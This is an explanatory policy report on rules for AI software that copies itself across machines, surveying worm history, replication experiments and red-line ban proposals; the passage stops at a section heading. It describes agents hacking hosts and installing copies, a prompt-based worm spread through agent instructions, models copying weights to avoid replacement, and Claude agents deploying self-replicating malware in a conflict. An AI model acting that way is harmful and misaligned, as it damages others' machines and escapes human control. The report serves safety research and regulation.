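# Rules on AI software that copies itself to other machines: prohibition, exceptions and verification

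## What it means for software to copy itself to other machines

Self-replicating software makes working copies of itself. Such programs have run on computer networks since the early 1970s, some written to do useful work and others to break in. Until recently, a programmer had to specify in advance every method the program could use to reach another computer. AI has removed that restriction. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses a language model to work out a separate approach to each machine it finds. The program spread through an isolated test network for days with no person directing it.

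Governments and AI developers could prohibit all AI software that copies itself to other machines, or they could allow exceptions, perhaps for network defenders, police or armed forces. Either rule needs an exact definition of copying, which is hard to write because much ordinary software routinely comes close to copying itself.

### Viruses and worms

A computer virus is code that adds itself to other programs and runs only when somebody runs one of them. A worm runs by itself and sends complete working copies of itself to other computers over a network. In *The Internet Worm Incident*, the computer scientist Eugene Spafford (1991) used this distinction to argue that a destructive program that had spread across the Internet in 1988 was a worm. It had been called a virus by some people who thought worms were harmless by nature because the earliest ones had done useful work. Spafford thought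 the name should depend on how a program spreads, because outsiders often cannot establish what its author intended and disagree about what counts as damage. The same reasoning applies to a legal definition. A rule that covered only malicious worms would exempt a developer with good intentions before anyone had looked at the code.

The US government definition in the IADC Lexicon's entry *Worm* includes both "self-replicating" and "self-propagating", which differ in meaning. Self-replication means that a program produces a working copy of itself on any machine, including the one where it already runs. Self-propagation means self-replication onto other machines, from which the copies can spread further. A program that only fills one computer with copies of itself is therefore self-replicating but not self-propagating.

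A program can also move to another machine without leaving a copy behind. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes an early program called Creeper on the Arpanet, the research network that preceded the Internet. Creeper would start printing a file, stop, transfer itself to another computer and continue there, so it occupied one machine at a time. A later version also left copies behind. In this report, a host is a machine on which a copy runs or could run.

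### What an AI agent needs in order to run elsewhere

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. The model is a large file of learned numbers, called weights, and does nothing by itself. The software around it, called the harness, feeds text to the model, carries out the commands in the model's output, stores notes and repeats the cycle. In the worm that Guan and colleagues built, the harness consisted of a memory, a set of tools for working on other machines, and a core that returned the results of earlier actions to the model.

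To run on a new host, the agent needs its harness and the harness's supporting software on that host, as well as access to a running model. It can copy the model's weights to the host, which must then have enough computing power to run them, usually a graphics processor (GPU). Alternatively, it can leave the weights where they are and have the harness query a model on another machine over the network. The worm of Guan and colleagues used both methods. Hosts with a suitable GPU received a copy of the model, while weaker ones, down to small household-type devices, received the harness and queried a GPU host. A rule that covered only copies of weights would not apply to any of the copies on those weaker machines.

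Published definitions differ on whether a copy must include the agent's own model weights. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines self-replication as an agent deploying its model weights, application code and runtime environment onto other machines without human supervision. Read strictly, this definition excludes a copy that uses a model from elsewhere. In one test from RepliBench, a set of tests built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a copy consists of "serving a set of model weights and running an agent script", and those weights could belong to a different model.

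An agent running on an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, can copy its own weights to another machine. Claude and GPT models stay on their companies' servers. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes experiments in which agents based on these models set up the same harness on a new host, but with another model's weights. Whether such an agent has copied "itself" depends on how the rule defines the word.

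AISI's *RepliBench* lists four things an agent would need to do to keep replicating in the outside world: obtain the weights, deploy itself onto new machines, acquire the money or computing power to run there, and keep its access to those machines while people try to remove it. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. The weights of an open-weight model are easy to obtain, so mainly the other three requirements limit its spread.

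Copying the file is also by far the least resource-intensive way for a model to reproduce. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) compares it with having a model train its own successor. Copying takes no more resources than any other file transfer and is exact, while training a successor took billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) and days of GPU time, and passed on only part of what the parent model had learned. Hintze adds that large models are so big that their covert spread would be easy to detect, at least on present hardware. That is less reassuring for small models, which Anthropic researchers warned could copy themselves onto smart televisions and appliances, as CBS News (2026) reported in *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices*.

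A program that needs a lot of outside help to copy itself still falls under the definition, because, as Hintze argues, nothing copies itself without help. A biological virus needs a cell's machinery, and people need mates and certain amino acids from food. Even the self-reproducing machine that the mathematician John von Neumann designed on paper, which builds its offspring from a description and then copies the description into it, works only under the rules of the artificial space it occupies. A program's dependence on outside help is useful in practice, since a host, a network or a model provider may be able to refuse what a copy needs from it.

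### Four questions inside the word "autonomous"

People tend to call copying autonomous when no person directs each step. The term combines four questions that have separate answers: who decided to make a copy, who chose the machine it went to, whether the owner of that machine agreed, and whether the copy can make further copies. The table lists the answers for three familiar kinds of software.

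| | Cloud service that adds copies under load | Automatic software update | Hostile worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided to copy? | The operator, through a rule written in advance | The publisher | The author at release, and the program from then on |
| Who chose the destination? | Scheduling software, from machines the operator rents | Each owner, by having installed the program | The program, from whatever it can reach |
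| Did the destination's owner agree? | Yes, by contract | Yes, usually at installation | No |
| Can the copies copy again? | No | No | Yes |

When a web shop gets busy, a control program starts extra copies of the shop's software and shuts them down when the rush is over, without anyone approving each copy. The shop's software does not copy itself, so switching off the control program ends the growth. In tests close to this case, Liu and colleagues gave an AI agent the task of keeping its own service running on a cluster of machines, and several models started far more copies than the task required. The machines and their owner were the same as in the ordinary case, but the agent now decided when to make copies.

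Consent to updates is weak because the owner typically agrees once, at installation, to whatever the publisher may send later, and few owners could say what they have accepted. The term "authorised copying" is also unclear unless it specifies who gave permission, since different parties can do so. An operator may authorise a program to copy itself, the owner of the receiving machine may agree to accept the copy, and a state may authorise the copying over that owner's objection, as when a court grants police a warrant.

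Software is not necessarily hostile just because its copies can copy themselves again. Shoch and Hupp mention that the small computers that routed traffic on the Arpanet could each take a fresh copy of their program from a neighbour, so the program passed from node to node as needed. This was something like an update that spreads as a worm does, and all the machines were part of the network the program served.

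A 2025 study described in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* similarly argued that the ability to copy itself does not alone make an AI system dangerous, and that autonomy, persistence, objectives and access to tools or networks matter far more. That seems right, but a regulator would have to break "autonomy" into specific parts before writing a rule that an inspector could check.

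### The worms at Xerox PARC

The "no" under consent in the table applies only to hostile worms. The first programs called worms had permission. John Shoch and Jon Hupp wrote them at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), where more than 100 Alto computers shared a local network and many sat idle at night. Shoch and Hupp wanted to use the idle machines as one large computer.

Each worm consisted of segments, one per machine, and each segment stored the number of machines the worm should occupy. The segments sent one another regular status reports. If one stopped reporting, the others assumed it had failed and looked for a replacement. A segment queried machines in order until one reported that it was idle, asked it to restart over the network, and sent it the worm program to load. A machine could not be forced to restart from outside, so software on the idle machine had to accept the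 request. Shoch and Hupp also left out any code for writing to disks, so they could promise colleagues that a worm would not touch a disk left in the drive.

They built several useful worms on this mechanism. One displayed a cartoon of the day on screens around the building. Another telephoned users with wake-up calls and kept the list of calls on several machines so that a single failure would not lose it. Others split the work of drawing animations among machines, or loaded a test program onto as many as 120 machines to find faulty network connections.

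The worm had been hard to control. Early in the experiments, the researchers left a small one running overnight on a few machines, only to test the mechanism that maintained its segments. In the morning they found that dozens of computers had crashed. When somebody restarted one, the worm took it over within moments and crashed it again. Some of the machines were behind locked doors. The researchers had worried vaguely about something like this, so they had built in an emergency stop, a special network message that made every segment halt. The message stopped the worm, but 100 machines around the building were left crashed.

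Shoch and Hupp never established the cause. They speculated that one copy had become corrupted on its way between machines, so that each new segment crashed as it started and the surviving segments kept looking for replacements. They understood some other failures better. If a worm has two segments and somebody disconnects the cable between them, each segment stops receiving reports, treats the other as dead and starts a new segment to replace it. After reconnection there are four segments instead of two, even though each segment correctly applied the right limit to what it could observe.

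In response, the researchers made segments exchange more information and shut themselves down if they repeatedly received no reports. They also wrote a separate "worm watcher", which monitored the network and could shrink or stop a worm that grew past set limits. After the initial test period, the worms ran without trouble, one of them for over a month.

### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm without permission onto the Internet, which then linked some 60,000 computers. According to the Second Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Morris* (1991), which upheld his conviction, he wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security. He meant the worm to spread widely without using enough computing time to interfere with normal work.

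Morris had foreseen the danger of copies piling up on one machine, so the worm checked each computer for an existing copy and was supposed to leave the computer alone if it reported one. But an administrator could defeat the worm by making a clean computer falsely report a copy, so Morris had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it received such a report. He also expected copies to disappear whenever someone shut a computer down, which typically happened every week or two.

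Morris's one-in-seven rule slowed the accumulation of copies but did not limit their number. After *n* checks, a machine would gain about *n*/7 extra copies, and Morris underestimated *n*. A single machine at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 infection attempts between midnight and 7:30 a.m. If every check had found an existing copy, the rule would have added about 32 copies to that machine. *n* was also growing, because each new copy searched for machines to infect.

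Spafford describes the mechanism differently from the court. On his reading of the program, one copy in seven never looked for other copies. When two copies did find each other, the one due to quit did a good part of its other work before quitting. On heavily loaded machines, where the check was most needed, timing errors could make it fail altogether, and both copies might then run indefinitely.

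The worm reached thousands of computers, and many slowed to a standstill or crashed. Morris contacted a friend at Harvard, who posted an anonymous warning at 3:34 the next morning with brief instructions for stopping the worm. The warning took well over 24 hours to arrive because the network was overloaded. Some sites had disconnected to protect themselves, which also delayed the repairs from programmers at Berkeley. At Xerox, the stop message had got through because the network still worked, and every segment contained code to shut down when it received the message. Morris's worm had no such code, and fixes could only be sent over the network it had overloaded.

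When a program copies itself, it also copies its programming errors. Both cases support this, although Shoch and Hupp had useful aims and the cooperation of the machines' users, while Morris had no permission and little caution. A mistake confined to one computer does damage there until somebody corrects it, but a self-propagating program carries the mistake to every host, and the mistake may be in the code meant to limit the copying. The overnight crash at Xerox is weaker evidence than the Morris worm because its cause remained a guess, but the disconnected cable shows the same problem without any guessing. An AI agent that copies its weights perfectly also copies all the original's faults, and correcting the original later does not fix the copies already running on other people's machines.

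## What AI systems have done in replication experiments

In most experiments on self-replicating AI, researchers tell an agent to copy itself, give it a place to put the copy and count the working copies. This measures capability, meaning what the agent can do when asked. Far fewer experiments have measured propensity, meaning whether an agent copies itself without being asked. Rule-makers need evidence on both, because a ban on telling agents to copy themselves would not stop an agent that does so without being told.

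### The evidence in 2025

Black, Stickland and colleagues at AISI built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families, each covering part of what an agent would need to replicate. No task required a model to replicate from start to finish. They ran five leading models on the tasks and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, but that the models managed many of the parts and were improving rapidly. AISI reported that the models were good at obtaining computing power and weak at setting up copies that would keep running.

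The best of the five, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate above 50% on 15 of the 20 families. The measure gives a model ten attempts and counts a single success as a pass, so a model can score well while failing most of its attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the model passes with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup>, which reaches 50% when *p* is about 7%. Ten attempts may be fair for an attacker who can retry freely, but they overstate the ability of an agent whose first failure would alert somebody.

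At about the same time, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested had copied themselves without human help. This result was more alarming, but the task was easier. In the team's first study, which had few trials, the agents took roughly 30 steps to copy files and type commands on a computer they already controlled. The agents did not have to break in anywhere, pay for anything or stay hidden.

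The AISI and Fudan results are compatible because the two teams asked different questions. AISI asked whether a model could replicate in the outside world, where it would have to find and keep its own machines. The Fudan team asked whether a model could copy itself once everything else was in place, and about a third of the systems could.

### Breaking in and copying

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, combined the break-in and the copying in one test. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran each trial on two virtual computers. The agent started on one, and the other hosted a website with no defences and a single, deliberately easy security flaw. The agent was given a single instruction to break in and install a model and harness there, and the run succeeded if the new copy answered a request. By the time of this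 test, Anthropic and OpenAI had both dropped replication from their formal safety thresholds.

The open-weight Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, copied their own weights, while the Claude and GPT agents installed the weights of the largest Qwen model. The number after each Qwen model's name is its size in billions of parameters (the learned numbers in its weights).

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
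|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

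Air and colleagues leave refusals out of the rates they report. This is the right choice for measuring capability, because somebody who has downloaded an open-weight model can reword the request or retrain the model until it complies. The rates over all runs are closer to what a careless user would get from the models as released. For GPT-5.4 and the largest Qwen model, they are less than half the rates without refusals.

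The clearest result is the improvement between generations. On the same task with the same kind of harness, the success rate rose from 6% for Anthropic's Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The comparison between companies is less certain. Air and colleagues write that the small Qwen3.6-27B already matches GPT-5.4, since both reached 33%. But with 48 and 36 runs, the 95% intervals are about 22% to 47% and about 20% to 50%, respectively. The set-ups also differed, in that the Qwen agent handed the copying to a second agent with an empty memory, while GPT-5.4 did the whole job in one session.

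Most failures came after the break-in. Qwen3.6-35B took full control of the target in 81% of its runs but produced a working copy in only 13%. The largest Qwen model took control in 64% of runs, but the second agent found the model files in only 26%. These models struggled mainly with the system administration needed to find a large file, move it, and get the software that runs it to work on an unfamiliar machine. The Fudan systems had managed some of this, but on machines they could already access.

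Sometimes the agent worked out that the same model was available on Hugging Face, a public website for AI models, and had the target download it from there instead of sending the weights itself. Nobody had suggested this. Opus 4.6 did it most often. A rule that defined replication as a transfer of weights from one host to the next would miss these copies, even though the result on the target is the same.

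### Copies that make copies

A copy that answers a request may still be unable to copy itself to another machine. To test this, Air and colleagues saved the state of a machine on which an agent had installed a copy, started that copy as the new attacker and gave it a fresh target with a different flaw. The largest Qwen model succeeded in 9% of runs at this second hop and 6% at the third. Combined with its 19% success rate at the first hop, this gives a chain with one attempt per hop about a one in a thousand chance of completing all three. The estimate is too low for a replicator that can keep trying and has enough targets.

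Palisade's researchers started each of those hops themselves. In another version of the experiment, the agent had to launch its successor without help, and the largest Qwen model did so in 2 of 32 runs.

The researchers also ran a demonstration on rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on the Canadian machine and then left it alone. It broke into the American machine, installed its weights and harness, passed on the instruction and started the copy. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the Finnish copy did the same to the Indian one. The three replications took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The last copy was still working when the researchers ended the experiment.

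One completed chain shows that this can happen, but not how often. The agents worked out how to enter each machine, but the researchers had set the route by configuring each machine so that the name in the instruction led to the next one. In terms of the four questions in the previous section, Palisade tested copies that could copy again but did not choose their destinations.

### The Toronto worm

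The worm that Guan and colleagues built at the University of Toronto had to find its own targets. They released it in an isolated virtual network of 33 hosts, a mix of Linux servers, Windows machines and small connected devices. Each host had at least one weakness of a kind common in company networks, and none had defensive software. The team ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each time.

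On average, the worm found 31.3 weaknesses, gained high-level access to 23.1 hosts and installed working copies on 20.4. The longest line of descent in any run was seven generations, and the average was 5.1. Guan and colleagues report that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 of 33 hosts is 70%. The 73.8% figure matches the 23.1 hosts exploited divided by the 31.3 weaknesses found. Their figure for replication, 61.8% of the network, is correct.

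The Toronto worm copied itself to about 88% of the hosts it controlled (20.4 of 23.1), while the largest Qwen model in Palisade's tests turned only about 30% of its break-ins into working copies. Part of the reason must be that copying was easier on many of the worm's hosts, because the weaker machines received only the harness and used a model elsewhere. The other likely reason is the harness itself, which the Toronto team built for this purpose. It divided the work into phases, kept discoveries in a structured memory and gave the model technical reference material when needed.

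The choice of harness matters for anyone who plans to regulate models by testing them. Guan and colleagues used an open-weight model small enough to run on a single GPU. Earlier evaluations, including RepliBench, had judged models of this class too weak to be a serious danger. Guan and colleagues argue that such models already reason well enough and mainly lack specialised knowledge, which a harness can supply. If they are right, a developer who releases a model after finding that it cannot replicate in a simple harness has learned little about what it will do in someone else's.

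The worm also exploited three weaknesses that became public only after its model's training had ended. While running, it read the public security notices and used them to work out how to exploit the weaknesses. Owners used to have more time to repair flaws. For example, a patch for the flaw behind WannaCry, a worm that encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems in 2017, was available months before the attack. Repairing one flaw also stopped an older worm that depended on it, whereas this one could look for another way in.

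The test provides much less evidence of how such a worm would fare in a working company. The researchers put weaknesses on every host and deliberately left out features that would conceal the worm. The first choice makes the worm look more capable than it would be in a company and the second makes it look less capable, but nobody has measured the size of either effect. The team released neither the worm's code nor, as Scientific American notes, the name of the model. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes the results hard for other researchers to check.

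Nicolas Papernot, who led the project, also stressed in an interview that the agent replicates by itself only after a human launches it (eNCA, *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop*, 2026).

### A worm made of messages

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) worked with OpenClaw, an open-source harness that people install on their own computers and connect to a model and to chat services. More than 40,000 copies were active in spring 2026. An OpenClaw agent keeps its standing instructions in text files, which it rereads every time it starts, and many of these agents share chat channels with other agents. AgentWorm moves neither weights nor a harness.

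The worm is a piece of text that one agent sends to another. The receiving agent adds the text to its own standing instructions. From then on, it follows the text and passes it on to the agents it talks to. The worm needs to contain only instructions, because the receiving agent already has a model and a harness.

Zhang and colleagues ran 2,250 trials of a worm attack on isolated private networks, covering five models, three routes of infection and three kinds of harmful instruction. The attack worked in 63% of trials. The rate rose to 82% when the worm travelled in an add-on package that one agent recommended to another, and none of the five models reliably caught attacks by that route. Some models blocked particular harmful instructions. The same attack worked at comparable rates on a second, independently written harness.

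The chains reached at most five hops. They ended mainly because each agent slightly rewrote the text it passed on, until the text stopped working. Copies of weights don't degrade this way. The decay is also a weak safeguard because it affected text that the models had to repeat in their own words, and an agent that passes on a link or a package instead gives the next agent an unaltered original.

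An existing OpenClaw setting that confines the agent to a closed-off part of the computer stopped the infection completely. Zhang and colleagues then looked at public configurations and found that almost none used effective controls of this sort. In this case, the obstacle is getting people to switch on a simple technical fix.

AgentWorm does not count as self-replicating AI under the Shanghai AI Laboratory's definition, because no weights or software move. Yet an AI agent on the second machine now works for the worm's author and recruits others. A rule limited to weights and harnesses would not cover this, and a rule broad enough to cover it would have to exempt ordinary messages in which one agent sends another useful instructions.

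### Household devices

Palisade's models and the Toronto worm needed powerful graphics processors somewhere in the network. In October 2026, two researchers at Anthropic asked whether a replicator could work without them. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) concluded that small models may be months away from copying themselves across cheap connected devices.

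*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) demonstrates several parts of self-replication separately, but does not show a small model doing all of it. One test divided a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 among 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, bought for about $55 each, because no single box had enough memory. The model ran at 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, it needs about 43 minutes to write 1,000 tokens, and a job requiring 100,000 tokens would take three days.

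This arrangement also complicates any limit on copying, because the 15 boxes together held one copy of the model. A limit of 15 copies would permit 225 such boxes, while a limit of 15 hosts would permit a single copy, so whoever writes the rule has to choose whether to count copies or hosts.

*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes another test, in which the researchers placed an agent on one of eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. The agent had to find the others and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. No other open-weight model in the test completed every step. The small ones, with up to 30 billion parameters, completed many of the steps but made mistakes in combining them.

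Small models did better when they only had to do the installation. One with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. When small models left notes for later copies, success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. A later copy can therefore be more capable than the original without any change to the weights, so testing the original before release would underestimate what later copies can do.

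The forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 extrapolates from their past rate of improvement on a simplified test. Zhou and Freeman expect such a replicator to spread slowly, with the number of copies doubling over a period of days. If each doubling took three days and nobody removed any copies, one copy would still become a million in about two months. The slow spread would give defenders time to respond, but only if they noticed it, and they would have no central point to switch off.

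Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, wrote on X that Anthropic had engineered the experiment to succeed and had still failed to show what the headline promised. He objected that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents were told to spread, and that the target devices required no password. The first two objections apply to almost every experiment in this field and would matter only if Anthropic had claimed that the agents acted on their own initiative. The missing password is a more serious problem, and Zhou and Freeman accept that it makes their results an upper bound. In a passage Saxton quotes, they write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

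In a more modest test at home, Saxton put a 1-billion-parameter model on a cheap computer with 4 GB of memory and gave it three rules and a list of three devices to control. The model followed the rules, but then reported switching on a garage light that wasn't on the list and doesn't exist. This was a single evening's test of one old model, but it fits the pattern in Anthropic's results. A model that fits easily on one household device is still much less dependable than one that needs 15 such devices.

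### Copying that nobody asked for

The agents in all of these experiments had instructions to spread, in some cases from the worm's text. There is less evidence that agents copy themselves without instructions, and that evidence depends heavily on what the agent already had permission to do.

In the load-balancing tests of Liu and colleagues, described in the previous section, several models started far more copies of their own service than the work required. According to Air and colleagues, another team reported in 2025 that more than half of the models it tested attempted self-replication under operational pressure. Those agents had access to a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines with software that starts and stops copies of programs on request. Starting copies is a normal way to handle load there. An agent that starts 20 copies when 3 would do may have misjudged the load or may be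 protecting itself against failure, and the number of copies doesn't show which. The distinction may not matter much to the owner, because a limit enforced by the cluster would stop both.

A threat of termination or replacement gives an agent a more direct reason to copy itself. Air and colleagues cite 2024 work by Meinke and colleagues in which leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that they would be replaced. This is closer to what people fear when they talk about an AI escaping. According to AISI's summary of research of this kind, however, the models did this to achieve goals somebody had specified. The researchers gave them a goal and then an obstacle, and copying was a way around it. This is weaker than evidence of a standing wish to survive, but it is no more comforting in practice, because nearly every useful agent has a goal and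 meets obstacles.

A case that appeared in August 2026 involved no threat of shutdown. Anthropic's researchers started three instances of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, and told each to convert the same shared program from Python into a different language, which made the three jobs incompatible. Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026) reports that none of the agents initially knew the others existed. The agents concluded that the interference with their work was deliberate, and within four hours of noticing one another they were fighting. They shut down one another's processes, and some deployed self-replicating malware, according to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*.

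The agents wrote the malware as a separate program, and Claude's weights stayed where they were, so this was not an AI copying itself. The word "self-replicating" also doesn't specify whether the malware spread to other machines or only copied itself on one. A ban on AI systems that replicate themselves might not cover this case, although such a ban surely ought to prevent an agent from writing and releasing a worm to finish a translation job.

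Anthropic designed the experiment to resemble behaviour it had already seen in real deployments, which makes the results harder to dismiss as a product of the test setup. According to 송 (2026), in *클로드 에이전트 3개 붙이자 자가복제 악성코드로 서로 공격*, Mythos 5 reached a peaceful settlement in 98% of cases, while the Sonnet and Opus models resorted to force. Resorting to force is therefore not a fixed property of capable agents. But 98% is a poor safety record for a system that runs millions of times, if the remaining 2% includes malware.

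### What the experiments leave untested

Nobody was defending the targets in these experiments. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted by Futurism, compared Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly" and expected the results to look far less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring. He is probably right that success rates would be lower, because Palisade's targets were easy by design, Toronto's hosts all had known weaknesses, and Anthropic removed the password.

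Hintze argued, and an outside expert told Live Science, that the models' size would also make them easy to notice on a monitored network. Stored at two bytes per parameter, even Qwen3.6-27B takes up 54 gigabytes, which takes six hours to transfer at 20 megabits per second. This is a good argument against a large model spreading unnoticed through a bank's network, but a poor one when the agent downloads the weights from a public website, sends only a harness, or spreads through text messages. It also assumes that someone is monitoring the network, and hardly anyone monitors a television's traffic.

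Long-term survival remains the largest gap in these results. RepliBench found models weakest at keeping their copies running, and the later experiments mostly did not test this again. Palisade switched its chain off after less than three hours. No copy in the Palisade, Toronto or Anthropic tests had to earn money, rent a machine, or recover after an owner wiped its host and fixed the flaw that let it in. Copies running on open models, which no company can switch off, would have to survive such a cleanup. The longest run, at Toronto, lasted seven days, and nobody tried to remove the worm during it.

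## The proposed ban and the arguments for and against it

The proposal to ban self-replicating AI predates most of the experiments on self-replication. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed it to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, well over a year before AISI published RepliBench. Since then, a group of Chinese and Western scientists, a World Economic Forum council and an international campaign have each written a version.

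Supporters of the ban call it a red line, meaning a prohibition on a use or behaviour of AI that holds regardless of benefit. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the idea partly to the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which prohibit certain risks as intolerable instead of managing them. Versions of the proposed ban differ by only a few words, which determine whether anyone could get permission to release software that copies itself.

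### The wording of the main proposals

In July, Russell (2023) named self-replication and breaking into other computers as unacceptable behaviours (*Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*). He said that a system that did either should be removed from the market at once, and its provider possibly fined. He also wanted providers to build in a working mechanism for shutting down a system and any copies it had made, and to use it when they detected self-replication. In his *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* that December, Russell (2023) asked for proof in advance that a system would not replicate itself, and proposed requiring every copy of an open-source system to register itself and carry code that let a regulator switch it off.

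Neither text makes an exception for self-replication with permission. However, *Behavioral red lines highlighted for AI safety* (Gu, 2025) quotes Russell telling reporters in Hong Kong that AI systems should not replicate "without permission". He may have been speaking loosely, but a rule with that wording would allow authorized replication.

Russell told the reporters that his red lines came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Western and Chinese researchers. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the Safe AI Forum and the Beijing Academy of AI hosted the second meeting in Beijing in March 2024, and Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award in computing, attended. The scientists wrote in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*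 (2024) that an AI system must not be able to copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". They applied this to both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability.

Russell was also one of nine contributors to the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, a 2025 article by members of its council on the future of AI. The article's entry on self-replication is the shortest of the four versions: AI systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves". Its introduction, however, refers to "unauthorized" self-replication.

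The Global Call for AI Red Lines began at the UN General Assembly in September 2025 and has more than 300 prominent signatories. The call lists no red lines, but its FAQ gives examples, including a ban on developing and deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The organisers add that the campaign does not focus on endorsing any specific line.

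| Proposal | What it prohibits | Permission it allows for | What developers must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, 2023 | Systems that replicate themselves | None stated | Proof that the system will not do it |
| IDAIS, 2024 | Systems able to copy or improve themselves | Explicit human approval and assistance | Rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or proofs |
| World Economic Forum, 2025 | Systems autonomously creating copies of themselves | None in the entry, though the introduction says "unauthorized" | Possibly a safety case, with formal proof as the ideal |
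| Global Call, 2025 | Developing or deploying systems capable of replicating | Explicit human authorisation | Left to negotiation, with licensing and audits suggested |

The Forum's list includes a possible exception for armed forces, but in a different entry, which says AI must not physically attack people except "(possibly)" in authorised settings such as regulated military uses that comply with the laws of war. The entry on self-replication has no exceptions. The contributors probably included the military exception because of a long-running argument about autonomous weapons, and had no comparable demand for self-copying AI in mind. They also stressed that putting an item on the list did not mean they advocated it as a regulation, so the lack of a military exception for self-replication is poor evidence that they considered one and rejected it.

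### What each wording would forbid

These proposals mix three kinds of ban. A government can forbid AI systems from copying themselves (the behaviour), forbid AI systems that could copy themselves (the capability), or forbid only copying that nobody has approved. The table applies each ban to the same four cases.

| | Ban on the behaviour | Ban on the capability | Ban on unapproved copying |
|---|---|---|---|
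| A model could copy itself but never has | Allowed | Prohibited | Allowed |
| Researchers tell an agent to copy itself between their own test machines | Prohibited | Prohibited | Allowed |
| A company's agent starts extra copies of itself within a quota the company set | Prohibited | Prohibited | Allowed, if setting a quota counts as approval |
| A criminal launches a worm, which then spreads by itself | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited only if the criminal's approval does not count |

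The first column applies the strictest reading of the ban. The World Economic Forum contributors say that such a ban holds even when the system is serving a human request, so the researchers' instruction would not exempt the copying. However, the word "autonomously" in their entry might exempt copying on instruction. That would allow most of the experiments described so far, along with any worm whose author told it to spread.

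A ban on unapproved copying has difficulty covering criminals, because a worm's human author explicitly approves of what the worm does. The Beijing statement addresses this by requiring human "assistance". If a person has to help with every copy, no program can spread by itself, whatever its author wants. But this also rules out a worm that a hospital releases on its own network to repair its machines. Read strictly, the statement is close to a complete ban on self-propagation, even though it appears to contain an exception.

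The Global Call attributes its example to a consensus of senior Chinese and US scientists, presumably the one reached in Beijing, but the example omits "assistance" and requires only authorisation. This wording would permit the hospital's use, but it would also permit the criminal's unless the final text specifies whose authorisation counts.

A capability ban avoids this difficulty but creates a bigger one. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the international debate on red lines is largely about capabilities, with developers having to show before release that a model lacks a specified one. It is rather late to require this for self-replication, because Palisade's agents have already broken into machines and installed working copies, and anyone can download Qwen3.6-27B, one of the models that did so. Developers also could not easily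 remove the ability, because it consists mostly of ordinary work that customers pay for, such as finding files, moving them and getting software to run.

The phrase "capable of replicating without authorisation" can be read more narrowly. If every copying request has to pass through a separate program that can refuse it, the system as a whole cannot copy itself without authorisation, even though the model inside it could do so elsewhere. This might work for a model that stays on its developer's servers, but it does not work for downloadable weights, because whoever downloads them can leave out the separate program.

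### Whether copying is easier to define than power-seeking

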